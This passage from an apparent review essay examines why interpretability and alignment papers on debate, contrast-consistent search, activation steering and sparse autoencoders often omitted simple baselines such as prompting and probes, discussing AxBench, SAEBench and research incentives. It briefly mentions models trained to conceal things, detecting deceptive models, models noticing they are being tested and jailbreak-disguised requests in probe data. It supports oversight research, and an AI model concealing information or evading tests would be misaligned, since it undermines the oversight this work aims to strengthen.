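Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, thought this probably made consultancy a weak baseline, so they also had the judge answer without any help. Earlier researchers had mostly made this comparison on a reading task where the debaters could see an article and the judge could not, so a judge working alone was almost certain to do badly. Kenton and colleagues extended the comparison to maths, logic, science and questions with pictures, where the judge saw everything the debaters saw but was usually a weaker model. They used nine tasks in all, with 128 questions each.

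Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. It clearly beat the unaided judge only on the reading tasks, and even there it did not help the weakest judge, Gemma 7B. On the other text questions, debate helped when GPT-3.5 was the judge (p = 0.037, just under the usual 5% threshold), made no significant difference for Gemini Pro 1.0 (p = 0.1), and made Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 less accurate. However, Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging debates between copies of itself, so the debaters were no more capable than the judge. On questions with pictures, debate made no significant difference.

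On the reading tasks, judges were most accurate when they could read the article. That result shouldn't count against debate, because the hidden article stands for knowledge that a human judge couldn't absorb. But any judge can answer alone in any setting, so if a judge does just as well alone as with the debate, the debate hasn't helped on average.

But average accuracy may not be the most important measure. Kenton and colleagues also tested cases where the models chose which answer to defend. On the text questions without an article, the model's choice was right 84% of the time. Judges tended to believe a consultant whether its answer was right or wrong. In a debate, they did slightly worse than with a consultant when the model's choice was right, but were much better at noticing when it was wrong. Someone who wants to catch a powerful model's mistakes might accept that trade. Researchers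 mainly propose debate as a way to train models, and these experiments involved no training, so the weak results against the unaided judge don't rule out that use.

### How prompting became a strong rival

Some baselines are weak when a paper appears and get stronger later. Early language models only continued text and were not yet trained to follow instructions. The CCS results for individual models show how much that training can matter.

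| Model | Asking, with balanced answers | CCS | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, which continues text | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA, a T5 model trained further to answer questions | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| T0, a T5 model trained further on tasks phrased as prompts | 90.5% | 77.6% | 90.5% |

Whether CCS looked worthwhile could depend on which model a team chose. CCS beat the baseline by nearly 13 points on T5 and trailed it by nearly 13 on T0. The T0 result exaggerates the difference between models because T0's developers had trained it on nine of the ten test datasets, and Burns and colleagues left it out of their averages for that reason. But even without T0 the lead varied, and on UnifiedQA it was less than two points.

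This explanation is most plausible for activation addition. Turner and colleagues worked mainly with GPT-2-XL, which was not trained to follow instructions, so asking it to talk about weddings might well have failed. Researchers can still prompt such a model with text to continue, such as the opening of a story set at a wedding. Li and colleagues' prompt of worked examples beat their own steering method on the original LLaMA-7B, which also had no instruction training. A prompt might have done less well on GPT-2-XL, which was a weaker model, but authors usually have no reason to leave out a baseline they expect to beat.

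The explanation doesn't work for later papers. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* used a chat model and included system prompts in its comparison. Claude 3 Sonnet, the model behind Golden Gate Claude, was a commercial assistant that followed instructions well, but the steering examples had no prompted version for comparison.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) report that their method loses to prompting, a comparison they call important for most practical applications. They also write that the comparison "can seem unfair", because developers trained the model specifically to follow instructions. Some researchers now object that prompting is too strong to be a fair baseline. This would be a good objection if the question were which way of editing activations works best. But for someone who wants a model to behave differently, that training is why prompting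 takes so little effort.

### Looking for something nobody has named

The case for skipping a comparison with supervised probes is strongest for SAEs, because training a probe requires choosing a concept in advance. If auditors don't suspect that a model recommends bottled water too often, they have no bottled water probe to compare with the SAE. A supervised probe's better performance on known concepts is little evidence of which tool would have led them to suspect the problem.

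This defence applies only when the SAE's user doesn't know what to look for. Jørgensen and Hansen improved SAE steering considerably by using labels to choose latents. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts by topic, and looked for latents that were active on posts with a given tag. Steering with the chosen latents came close to LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, on the AxBench tests. But anyone with tagged posts can also use difference-in-means, so that simple baseline is available again. It is also available to someone searching a dictionary for a deception latent, because they already have the concept and could write examples of it.

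Some simple baselines, such as neurons, PCA directions and the varied prompts in AuditBench, can be used even when nobody has named the concept. So the defence justifies leaving out a probe for each concept, but a paper that recommends SAEs for discovery still has to compare them with other discovery methods.

### Where the excuse runs out

Sorting baselines by the information they need separates the excusable omissions from the rest.

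| Method | What will be missing | Baselines that need it | Baselines that don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS and ICM | Correct answers to hard questions | A probe or fine-tuning on those answers | Asking the model, PCA, a probe trained on easy questions |
| Weak-to-strong training | Reliable labels | Fine-tuning on correct labels | Fine-tuning or prompting with the flawed labels |
| Debate | A judge who can take in all the evidence | A judge who reads the whole article | A judge who answers alone, a single adviser |
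| SAEs for discovery | The name of the concept | A probe for that concept | Neurons, PCA, exploratory prompts |
| Steering a dishonest model | The model's cooperation | An instruction to be honest | Fine-tuning on examples |

Even when a paper has a good reason to omit a baseline, running it can be worthwhile if the paper explains what the result means. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) aimed to find concepts without labels, but also trained supervised probes. It asks readers to treat the result "as a bound rather than a scoreboard". Its method, which contrasts the averages of two groups of activations, recovered about 97% of what the supervised probes achieved. The probes also showed which concepts the method tended to miss, because for those concepts the labels revealed information that the simpler contrast had not found.

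The last row of the table is the hardest to apply, because researchers can still prompt a dishonest model, though the prompt is likely to fail. They can test this by training a model to conceal something and then prompting it. AuditBench did this, and several prompting tools worked better than its tools for reading activations. In any case, neither Turner and colleagues' wedding vector nor Templeton and colleagues' steering examples involved a model that was trying to deceive anyone.

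## The absence of agreed tasks

One explanation for the missing baselines is that nobody had agreed what the new alignment methods should be good at. Researchers can compare two methods only on a task that both can attempt, and for years the inventors of alignment methods had few such tasks in common. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) wrote that interpretability researchers often compared new methods with old ones through improvised tests, whose results might not hold elsewhere. The paper introduced a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks, data and scoring rules on which anyone can test a method.

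The complaint combines several obstacles, which excuse different omissions. One is that nobody knows which concepts a language model really uses, so nobody can count how many of them an SAE has found. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave this as the reason it was so unclear how well SAEs worked, and they doubted whether a list of "true" concepts exists. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes a partial workaround, which is to build small networks that carry out a known program and see whether a method finds the program. Those networks may be too unlike the ones that ordinary training produces. This obstacle affects only claims about what is inside a model, whereas steering papers make claims about the text a model writes, which anyone can read.

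Researchers also had no shared data. When Wu and colleagues published AxBench in January 2025, they wrote that no benchmark allowed direct comparisons between steering methods, and that earlier tests covered a few tasks or had the model continue a fixed opening. There was no consensus on which networks to study either, and Sharkey and colleagues ask what the field's equivalent of the fruit fly should be. Without shared data, a reader can't compare the results of two steering papers to see which method is better. But researchers can still include a simple baseline by running a prompt on whatever task they chose to demonstrate their method.

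Researchers disagreed about which tasks mattered. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that a benchmark is "a claim as to what should be considered important to a field". An author might reasonably think that losing to a prompt at making a model talk about weddings would mean very little. But then success at that task would also mean very little, and papers still reported such successes.

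### Reconstruction and sparsity

Without an agreed task, SAE researchers used scores that need no labels because they come from the training objective. Sparsity, usually written L0, is the average number of latents active per token, and researchers typically aim for 20 to 200 out of tens of thousands. Reconstruction error is the average squared difference between the SAE's reconstructed activations and the original ones.

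A related score, loss recovered, measures how much the error matters to the model. Researchers swap the real activations for the SAE's reconstruction, let the model carry on predicting text, and calculate

loss recovered = (H₀ − H\*) / (H₀ − H)

Here H is the unmodified model's prediction loss (lower is better), H\* is the loss with the reconstruction, and H₀ is the loss with the activations set to zero. If these are 2.5, 3.0 and 12.5, the score is 9.5/10, or 95%. A score this high can still hide serious damage, because the comparison is with a model that performs very badly once its activations are set to zero. Sharkey and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI researchers put an SAE with 16 million latents into GPT-4, and the model then predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power.

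An SAE can always reconstruct better by using more latents at once, so researchers plot reconstruction against sparsity and judge a new variant by whether its curve is better than those of earlier variants. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) wrote that recent SAE development had focused mainly on this curve, which was often the main result reported for a new design.

Progress on the sparsity-reconstruction curve is weak evidence that an SAE is useful. An SAE with unlimited latents could give every activation its own latent. It would then reconstruct perfectly with one latent active at a time, but it would be a lookup table that explains nothing.

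Real SAEs have a milder form of the same fault, called feature absorption. Suppose a model represents both "begins with e" and "elephant". On the word "elephant", an accurate dictionary would activate two latents, one for each. Training penalises the extra activation, so the SAE gets a better sparsity score by building the letter into the elephant latent and leaving the letter latent inactive. Anyone who uses the letter latent to find words beginning with e will then miss "elephant", and they won't be able to tell from the latent's other examples.

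Tests on synthetic data by Korznikov and colleagues show that an SAE can get a respectable reconstruction score and still fail at the goal of recovering the true features. In the easier of their two settings, where all 3,200 true features were equally common, one popular type of SAE accounted for about 67% of the variance in the data, but only three of its latents closely matched a true feature. Another type recovered nearly all the features in that setting, so the failure isn't inevitable.

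Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs and found a similar mismatch on real models. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries running from coarse to fine concepts, reconstructed slightly worse than the leading designs. But at the usual levels of sparsity they did best on five of the benchmark's eight measures, including how well single latents matched known concepts.

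Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 working on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and improved these scores. In December 2025, the team said it had made significant tactical errors and would have progressed much faster if it had measured its work on downstream tasks. It had wanted to know whether SAEs could give a readable account of any activation, but felt it had learned little either way in the six months after Anthropic's first major SAE paper. A perfect reconstruction would have been wonderful, but nobody could say what a somewhat smaller error made possible.

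The team gave this account in hindsight, after it had already made SAEs a lower priority, and nobody can test what would have happened in 2024 with different measures. Still, the team was criticising its own work. Its account also suggests that researchers can omit a baseline without deciding to, because competing on reconstruction never requires them to test a prompt or a probe.

### Google DeepMind's probing study

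The same team had tried a downstream task before reaching that judgement. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs would eventually help with ambitious goals, such as detecting a deceptive model, then SAEs should already make something new possible. They wanted a task they could score objectively, that people outside interpretability cared about, and where SAEs might have an advantage. They chose detecting requests with harmful intent, including requests disguised by jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safety training).

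Sparse probes were expected to generalise better than ordinary linear probes. An ordinary linear probe is dense, meaning it uses every number in the activations, so it can pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. A sparse probe uses only a few sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents. If those latents represented real concepts such as danger or violence, the sparse probe should not rely on the accidental differences and should work better on unfamiliar requests.

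The training set had 4,046 examples, with harmful requests from one public collection and harmless ones from another. The researchers disguised some of the harmful requests with four jailbreaks and made harmless requests that looked harmful, for instance by asking the model to count the words in a dangerous instruction. The shifted test set had 3,850 examples from different collections. It used two new jailbreaks and new ways of making harmless requests look harmful, such as asking the model to repeat dangerous text in capitals. The model was the nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, an open model from Google.

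The researchers measured each probe's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random harmful request higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The dense probe's AUROC was 1.0 on the training and validation examples and about 0.999 on the shifted test.

A probe on a single latent couldn't fit even the training examples. Sparse probes on around 20 latents fitted them and did nearly perfectly on ordinary test examples, but they were distinctly worse on the shifted ones. The researchers had predicted the opposite. They suspected that their SAEs had been trained on too little real conversation, but training them further on chats closed only about half of the gap.

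In another test, the researchers trained dense probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the real activations. Performance dropped by about 0.002 on ordinary test examples and by 0.048 on the shifted ones. This suggests that the reconstructions had lost some information that mattered mainly on the shifted data.

SAEs did help the researchers find a flaw in their data. In an early version of the study, one of the latents that best separated the two collections seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers then noticed that only the harmless collection contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before the final comparison. Removing them probably made the dense probe look more robust than it otherwise would have.

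Smith and colleagues were cautious about drawing conclusions from one task. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would have given poor sparse probes. They came to doubt that an ideal SAE should beat a dense probe on this task. The task also turned out to be too easy. The dense probe scored 0.999, which an SAE could at best match, so the study could show that SAEs were unnecessary for this task but could hardly have shown that they were better.

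The study suggests that researchers did not have to wait for an agreed task. Smith and colleagues made their own, largely from existing collections of requests, without needing anyone else to accept it first.

### AxBench

Wu and colleagues built a much broader test of both steering and detection. They used two instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models, with two billion and nine billion parameters, and tested two layers of each. This gave them four steering tasks and four detection tasks, each with 500 concepts. The concepts came from published descriptions of SAE latents for these models. A commercial language model wrote 72 examples of each concept for training, and the researchers paired them with 72 answers that lacked it.

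For steering, a model had to work the concept into its answers to ten ordinary instructions. A language model acting as judge gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept (c), how well it addressed the instruction (i), and how fluent it was (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer's overall score is zero if any of its three component scores is zero. An answer with 2 for the concept, 2 for fluency and 0 for the instruction therefore scores 0, rather than the arithmetic mean of 1.33. This prevents a method from winning by making the model write about a concept, such as bridges, regardless of what the user asked.

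The steering methods had a tuning advantage. For every concept, the researchers tried 14 steering strengths, kept the one that did best on half of the instructions, and reported its score on the other half. A language model wrote the prompt for each concept in a single attempt. The table averages the steering scores over each model's two layers, and the detection scores (AUROC) over all four layers.

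| Method | Steering, 2B model (0–2) | Steering, 9B model (0–2) | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT, which trains a small edit to the activations | 0.71 | 0.77 | – |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts only) | 0.68 | – | – |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.64 | 0.59 | – |
| ReFT-r1, the researchers' own steering method | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.938 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.942 |
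| SAE | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.695 |
| SAE, latent chosen using labels | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.940 |
| Word counts | – | – | 0.914 |

Prompting tied with LoReFT on the smaller model and led on the larger one, where steering methods did no better than they had on the smaller. This fits the evidence from Gemini and the T5 family that prompting improves more than other methods as models get better at following instructions.

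Difference-in-means beat the SAEs at both detection and steering. The linear probe was among the best at detection but among the worst at steering, so a direction that tracks a concept may be a poor one to steer with. This is a reason to test simple baselines on the task for which a method is proposed, rather than on a related one.

The detection results are weaker evidence than the steering results. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, close to the best methods. Wu and colleagues attribute its success to statistical quirks of text written by language models. A test that word counting nearly solves is a poor measure of which method has the best access to a model's concepts. The prompting score for detection also came from a separate commercial model reading the text, not from Gemma.

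The SAE's detection score was low partly because its latents had bad descriptions. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to pick a latent, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. They concede that the SAEs performed poorly at least partly because the automatic descriptions lean towards individual words and miss abstract ideas. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* makes the related objection that AxBench takes its concepts from those descriptions instead of from explicit definitions of behaviour. The SAEs for the smaller Gemma also came from the version without instruction training, because no others existed.

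Even with these objections, SAEs still look weak as steering tools on AxBench, since choosing the latent with labels slightly lowered the steering score. Better ways of choosing latents have since narrowed the gap. But the objections do limit what the ranking means. AxBench measures whether a model can bring up a topic on request while staying helpful, which is close to what developers train chat models to do. Someone who wants to stop a model from noticing that it is being tested, as Lindsey's team did, would learn little from AxBench.

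### Later benchmarks

SAEBench followed in March 2025. Its eight measures cover reconstruction, how easily a language model can describe the latents, and practical tasks such as making a model forget dangerous biology. It mainly compares SAEs with other SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues mention that baseline methods beat SAEs on several of the tasks, which they kept for variety, but the details are in an appendix. In one comparison with a simple alternative, detecting a concept from very few values, every SAE clearly beat a classifier that used equally few of the model's raw activation values.

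The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller and colleagues released the next month, gives simple alternatives more prominence. Its four tasks are choosing the right name to end a sentence, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. One track scores methods for finding the parts of a network that perform a task, and the other scores methods for finding where the network represents a concept. In the second track, a supervised method did best, and SAE latents were no better than the model's unprocessed activation values. The benchmark keeps part of its test data private so that entrants can't tune to it. Several teams then entered a public contest on the same terms, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial gains from some of their new methods.

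In 2026 researchers were still filling gaps in AxBench. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) points out that AxBench checks for only two side effects, loss of fluency and failure to follow instructions, and describes the existing tests as fragmented. *RealControlBench* (2026) evaluates eight "baselines", none of which is fine-tuning: the unmodified model, an instruction in the prompt, and six ways of steering activations.

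### Benchmarks that mislead

Agreeing on a bad task does harm because everyone then optimises for the same wrong thing. Reconstruction and sparsity were in effect an agreed standard for SAEs, and the Google DeepMind team thinks it lost time by following that standard.

SAEBench was meant to improve on that standard, but parts of it have since failed an audit in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026). For one of the failed measures, researchers start with a classifier trained on biased data, such as data in which every doctor is male. They delete the latents most associated with gender and see how much of the bias goes away. For the other, they delete the latents that matter most for recognising one profession and check that the classifiers for other professions still work.

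With 500 latents deleted, both scores fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. Chanin also tested the measures on artificial data with 16,384 known features, where he could construct a perfect dictionary. On the bias measure at its standard setting, the perfect dictionary scored below 11 of 35 ordinary SAEs. He recommends dropping both measures. Matryoshka SAEs had done best on five measures, including these two, so part of their reported advantage is now in doubt.

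Benchmark results also depended on chance. Chanin trained four similar SAE designs from three random starting points each, and on several measures each starting point gave a different winner. Running the benchmark once therefore could not show which design was better on those measures. The most reliable measure was a version of concept detection that uses 113 datasets instead of the original five.

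Chanin helped build both SAEBench and the artificial data, so he had no obvious reason to be hard on the benchmark. But the artificial data are a weak point. The bias measure's correlation with true quality ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across reasonable versions of the data, and nobody knows which version is most like a language model.

The audit is a strong argument against choosing between two similar SAEs on a small difference in score, but it does little to justify omitting a prompting baseline. In AxBench, prompting averaged 0.894 and SAEs 0.165, out of a maximum of 2. Noise in the judge's scores could make the size of that gap uncertain, but it is unlikely to have produced the gap. The remedy for a misleading benchmark is also one or more better comparisons, because a paper with no comparison gives readers even less protection against a wrong conclusion.

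### Whether baselines waited for benchmarks

If authors omitted simple baselines because there were no agreed tasks, these baselines should have been rare before 2025 and common afterwards. They should also have been missing mainly where no usable task existed.

The first prediction fits the papers that came after AxBench fairly well. Steering papers now often report a prompting score, and Heyman and Vandeputte even underline each steering result that beats prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen reported losing to prompting on the same benchmark. Once a benchmark includes a prompting baseline, later papers can copy its score, and a results table without it looks incomplete.

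But AxBench may not be the only reason comparisons improved. Wu and colleagues cite two critiques from 2024 that had already faulted tests of steering for covering few methods at a toy scale. Growing doubt about steering could have led to both AxBench and the better comparisons in other papers. SAEBench also shows that a benchmark presents simple baselines to its readers only if its designers choose to.

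A lack of agreed tasks does not explain the omission of simple baselines before 2025 very well. TruthfulQA was publicly available by June 2023, when Li and colleagues used it to compare their steering method with a few-shot prompt. Turner and colleagues said they could control sentiment, and a classifier trained on labelled film reviews could have scored both steered and prompted text. Such reviews were standard material, and Burns and colleagues had used them in 2022. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* tested system prompts in December 2023, more than a year before AxBench. Anthropic's comparison of SAE latents with linear probes, on text about biological weapons, also predated AxBench. Sharkey and colleagues list attempts since 2020 to test interpretability tools on realistic tasks, with no consistent sign that the tools helped. They add that fair comparisons on tasks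 that weren't cherry-picked were still uncommon.

The explanation is most convincing for SAEs between late 2023 and late 2024. Researchers had not settled what SAEs were for, and they had a steadily improving score that could not be applied to prompts or probes. This could well explain why about a year passed before anyone published a careful comparison with probes.

The absence of agreed tasks explains much less well why steering demonstrations omitted simple baselines, because the researchers had already chosen what the model should do. Turner and colleagues counted wedding words. Templeton and colleagues had no score for Golden Gate Claude, but they wanted the model to bring up the bridge, a task they could set without anyone else's agreement. Wu and colleagues later used the Golden Gate Bridge as their worked example of how to turn a concept into an AxBench test.

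## What conferences, laboratories and forums reward

Turner and colleagues could have compared their method with a prompt by counting wedding words in the outputs, even without an agreed task. They may have had little to gain from doing so. According to the incentive explanation, researchers get more credit for inventing a method than for comparing existing ones, a strong baseline can only make the new method look less impressive, and readers don't mind if it is missing. A researcher who wanted a successful career would then do best to invent a method and compare it with something weak.

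The claim about strong baselines is partly arithmetic. A method's lead is its own score minus the best score among the alternatives in the comparison:

lead = method's score − max(alternatives' scores)

A method's lead is measured over the best alternative tested, so adding another alternative can shrink the lead but never increase it. In the invented example of a model admitting uncertainty, adding the prompt turns steering's 50-point lead over the unmodified model into a 15-point deficit. But credit doesn't have to depend on the size of the lead, because a five-point lead over a good prompt should impress an informed reader more than a 50-point lead over doing nothing. How well this explains the missing baselines therefore depends on the readers, and conference reviewers, companies and forum users don't all want the same thing.

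### New methods at conferences

In *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) counted how many explainability papers propose new methods. They searched the abstracts of 2023 and 2024 papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three leading machine-learning conferences, for words such as "interpretability". They then used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to select the papers that were mainly about explaining machine-learning models. The model answered 20 yes-no questions about each of the 617 selected papers. It classified 77% as proposing a new method, 17% as proposing a new way to evaluate explanations, and 11% as including a study with users.

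The researchers checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 22 (88%). With so few checks, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. The checks were also spread over 20 questions, so probably only one or two concerned new methods. Still, it is usually easy to tell whether a paper proposes a method, and new methods would probably remain the majority even if the model made many mistakes.

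The survey measured what researchers published, not what reviewers preferred, which is a bigger problem for the incentive explanation. Suppose that 770 of 1,000 submissions proposed new methods and a conference accepted a quarter of every kind of paper. New methods would then make up 77% of the accepted papers without any favouritism. Detecting a preference would require acceptance rates for each kind of paper. Even those would not show whether researchers wrote so many papers about new methods because of incentives or for other reasons, such as enjoying inventing things.

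A preference for new methods could explain why few researchers write papers that only compare existing methods. It wouldn't by itself explain a missing baseline, because a paper that introduces a method can also include simple prompting in its results. The preference could explain the omission only if reviewers or readers also didn't penalise it.

In a separate survey, Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods why they chose a method. 52.9% mentioned that it was easy to implement or well documented, 47.1% mentioned its popularity, and only 29.4% mentioned rigorous research behind it. Users with these priorities would give an inventor little reason to add a strong baseline. But 34 people are too few to represent a field, and most of them had used methods that score how much each part of an input mattered to a decision, not steering vectors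 or SAEs.

Moshkovitz and colleagues want reviewers to treat defining a problem and designing an evaluation as contributions in their own right, which implies that reviewers undervalue this work. Their count supports the change they advocate. They also exempt research on a model's internals aimed mainly at scientific understanding, so their criticism applies better to a method offered as a tool than to the SAE papers of 2023.

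### What became of the early papers

Among the prominent papers on label-free probing, steering and SAEs, those that did well at conferences tended to include simple baselines. This suggests that conferences did not encourage researchers to leave them out.

| Paper | Where it appeared | Simple baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | ICLR 2023, poster | Asking the model, PCA |
| Li and colleagues | NeurIPS 2023, spotlight | Few-shot prompt and fine-tuning on the main benchmark |
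| *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* | ICLR 2024, poster | Neurons, PCA |
| *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* | ACL 2024, Outstanding Paper Award | System prompts, fine-tuning |
| Turner and colleagues, 2023 version | Forum post, then preprint | Missing for steering |
| Zou and colleagues | Preprint | Few-shot prompt for reading activations, missing for steering towards honesty |
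| Bricken and colleagues | Anthropic's own site | Neurons |
| Templeton and colleagues | Anthropic's own site | Neurons, but no prompt for steering |

All four conference papers included a simple baseline for their main claim. The two steering papers among them received special recognition, although one reported that a few-shot prompt had beaten its method. The three steering papers that omitted a prompting baseline were all released without conference acceptance.

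Eight papers chosen for their prominence can't establish a rule, and the difference could have several causes. Reviewers may have demanded baselines, or authors planning to submit to a conference may have included them because they expected that demand. Li and colleagues had their few-shot comparison in June 2023, and the Llama 2 paper had its system prompts that December, both before the conference had made its decision. The second explanation therefore fits these two papers better, but under either one, conferences would have encouraged comparisons.

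Conference review also has limits. For its 2023 conference, ICLR gave reviewers from 12 to 24 October to write their reviews, followed by a discussion with the authors. A hurried reviewer can more easily spot an error in a table than notice a missing baseline. Li and colleagues' paper also received a spotlight even though it didn't test prompts on the three further datasets and its abstract didn't mention the prompt's better score. Researchers can include a baseline to satisfy a reviewer and still draw attention away from it.

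### Activation addition's later version

Activation addition is an example of an informal result that researchers later expanded for a conference. In May 2023, a reader of the original post said that people in a DeepMind reading group had wondered why there was no paper, and one of the researchers replied that they were working on a conference version. Turner and colleagues' version for ICLR 2025 used newer models and compared the method with several others.

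In one test, a model had to continue a film review with the opposite sentiment. A classifier checked whether the sentiment had changed, and another model measured disfluency, or how hard the text was to predict (lower is better).

| Condition | Positive to negative | Negative to positive | Disfluency, positive to negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 20.7% | 20.0% | 17.2 |
| Prompt | 26.5% | 24.6% | 17.9 |
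| Activation addition | 39.5% | 34.9% | 29.2 |
| Best competing method | 47.1% | 45.9% | 17.0 |

When the task was to turn a positive review negative, the prompt reduced activation addition's lead from 18.8 points to 13.0, though activation addition's text was much less fluent. Including the missing baseline could therefore have helped the paper, at least on this task and model. The most damaging comparison was with a more elaborate method, which combines several models with a classifier and beat activation addition on both success and fluency.

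Activation addition did worse on toxic text. On one standard set of prompts, it reduced toxicity by 20%, compared with 29% for the best method. On posts from 4chan's politics board, it reduced toxicity by 6%, compared with 37%. The researchers explained that their method had initially seemed the best available for reducing toxicity and for one kind of sentiment change, but that stronger methods had since appeared. They acknowledged in the abstract that theirs was not the best.

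This paper was much more candid, but its toxicity table had no row for an ordinary prompt. In a new test of topic steering, the researchers generated 1,000 continuations for each topic and compared them only with 1,000 from the unmodified model. They wrote that steering might bring out abilities that prompting can't, but acknowledged that prompting is more flexible and uses even fewer resources. They included a prompt in one experiment but still left it out of the kind of experiment that had lacked one in 2023.

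The changes don't show what caused them. Reviewers may have asked for some of the comparisons, but two years of competing methods had also made them harder to leave out.

### When the missing comparison becomes a paper

Conferences also accept papers that report negative results about popular methods. AxBench, which reported that even simple baselines outperform SAEs, appeared at ICML 2025. So did *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues' unfavourable study of classifiers built on SAEs. A year earlier, NeurIPS had accepted a study by Tan and colleagues. According to *A sober look at steering vectors for LLMs*, that study showed substantial limits to the reliability of contrastive activation addition, a method whose paper had just won an award at ACL.

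These papers are evidence that researchers can get credit for comparing methods. AxBench is a less clear example because it also introduced a large benchmark and a new steering method, either of which could have appealed to reviewers who value novelty. The classifier study and the reliability study are clearer examples, since their main contribution was to test methods that others had proposed.

Researchers may take less interest in missing baselines when a method is less prominent. Bashkansky et al. added some missing baselines to the experiments on contrast-consistent search, including one that takes the model's answer from an intermediate layer instead of the last. Their paper appeared at an ICML workshop, which is smaller and less prestigious than the main conference. The original method had appeared at a main conference, but the two papers also differed in scope and ambition, so they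 are weak evidence of unequal treatment.

The cases suggest, more specifically, that researchers get more credit for testing a famous method against a simple baseline than for including that test when they introduce a method. A second team can publish the finding that a prompt beats a famous method because it is news. In the paper that introduces the method, the same finding is mostly bad news for the researchers, and the method may never become famous. This incentive can delay comparisons even if no one hides anything.

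This version fits SAEs well. Prominent papers applied them to language models in 2023, Anthropic made them famous in May 2024, and two conference papers tested them against simple baselines in early 2025. It fits steering vectors less well, because the Llama 2 paper included a comparison with prompting about seven months after the first activation addition post, and the comparison served as a selling point for the paper's own method.

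### Companies that publish their own research

Anthropic published its two best-known SAE papers on its own site, so they did not have to pass conference review. It could still benefit from attention, which helps a company recruit researchers and present itself as serious about safety. Golden Gate Claude attracted a lot of attention, and it would have seemed less striking beside answers from a model simply prompted to talk about the bridge.

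Stephen Casper, who has criticised the field's priorities since at least 2023, raised this concern in *EIS XIII* (2024), soon after the paper came out. He was increasingly concerned about how Anthropic used safety to justify and promote its interpretability work. He thought the paper made sweeping claims, such as that SAEs "produce interpretable features for large models", that went beyond what it had demonstrated. It also left out earlier work on interpretability illusions, in which part of a network seems to represent one clear idea until someone tests it on different data. Casper argued that peer review normally reduces such problems, but that Anthropic's research doesn't go through it.

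His argument is plausible, but he objected to overstatement and missing literature, not to a missing prompt. Peer reviewers might have asked for the prompt, but they let Li and colleagues omit it from their further datasets. Publishing without review does not always lead to weak comparisons either. Anthropic's study of classifiers for text about biological weapons appeared on the same site and recommended the ordinary probe where accuracy mattered most.

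Companies also have a reason to run baselines that universities often lack, because they may use the result. A company that deploys the worse of two classifiers bears the consequences. Turner and Kurzeja's project on steering Gemini ended once prompting matched steering's performance, because a steering vector that doesn't beat a prompt is no use to a product team. This incentive is strongest when a method is close to deployment, so it was weaker for the wedding vector and Golden Gate Claude, neither of which was meant to become a product.

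Google DeepMind's treatment of SAEs is the clearest evidence that company interests alone do not explain the missing baselines. The company had released a large collection of SAEs for its Gemma models. One of AxBench's co-authors estimates that repeating the training would cost more than $200,000 in computing time, not counting the cost of producing and storing the activations. The team that had worked on SAEs nevertheless published a comparison in which they did worse than a linear probe, and announced that it was making SAE research a lower priority.

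Smith and colleagues published this comparison as an informal post instead of a conference paper. Negative results may earn too little credit to justify the work of a formal paper, but a post is also quicker to write, and it reached the researchers who were deciding whether to work on SAEs. A conference's approval may have added little for a company team that wanted to change those researchers' minds.

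### How forum readers responded

Much early alignment research appeared first on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked websites where readers vote and comment on posts. Readers responded enthusiastically to the first activation addition post, though its evidence was limited to examples and a few measurements. One reader called it the most impressive concrete result in alignment so far, but later ranked RLHF higher. The moderators highlighted the post but said they were very unsure how useful the technique would be.

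Some readers asked for comparisons with existing techniques. One pointed to task vectors, in which researchers fine-tune a model, subtract the old weights from the new ones, and add or remove the difference to change the model's behaviour. Activation addition needed far less data and computation, but the reader wanted to know whether it also performed worse, and said that reviewers at most machine-learning conferences would probably demand such a test. Another participant agreed that it would be sensible to ask for a direct comparison, for instance on reducing toxic text.

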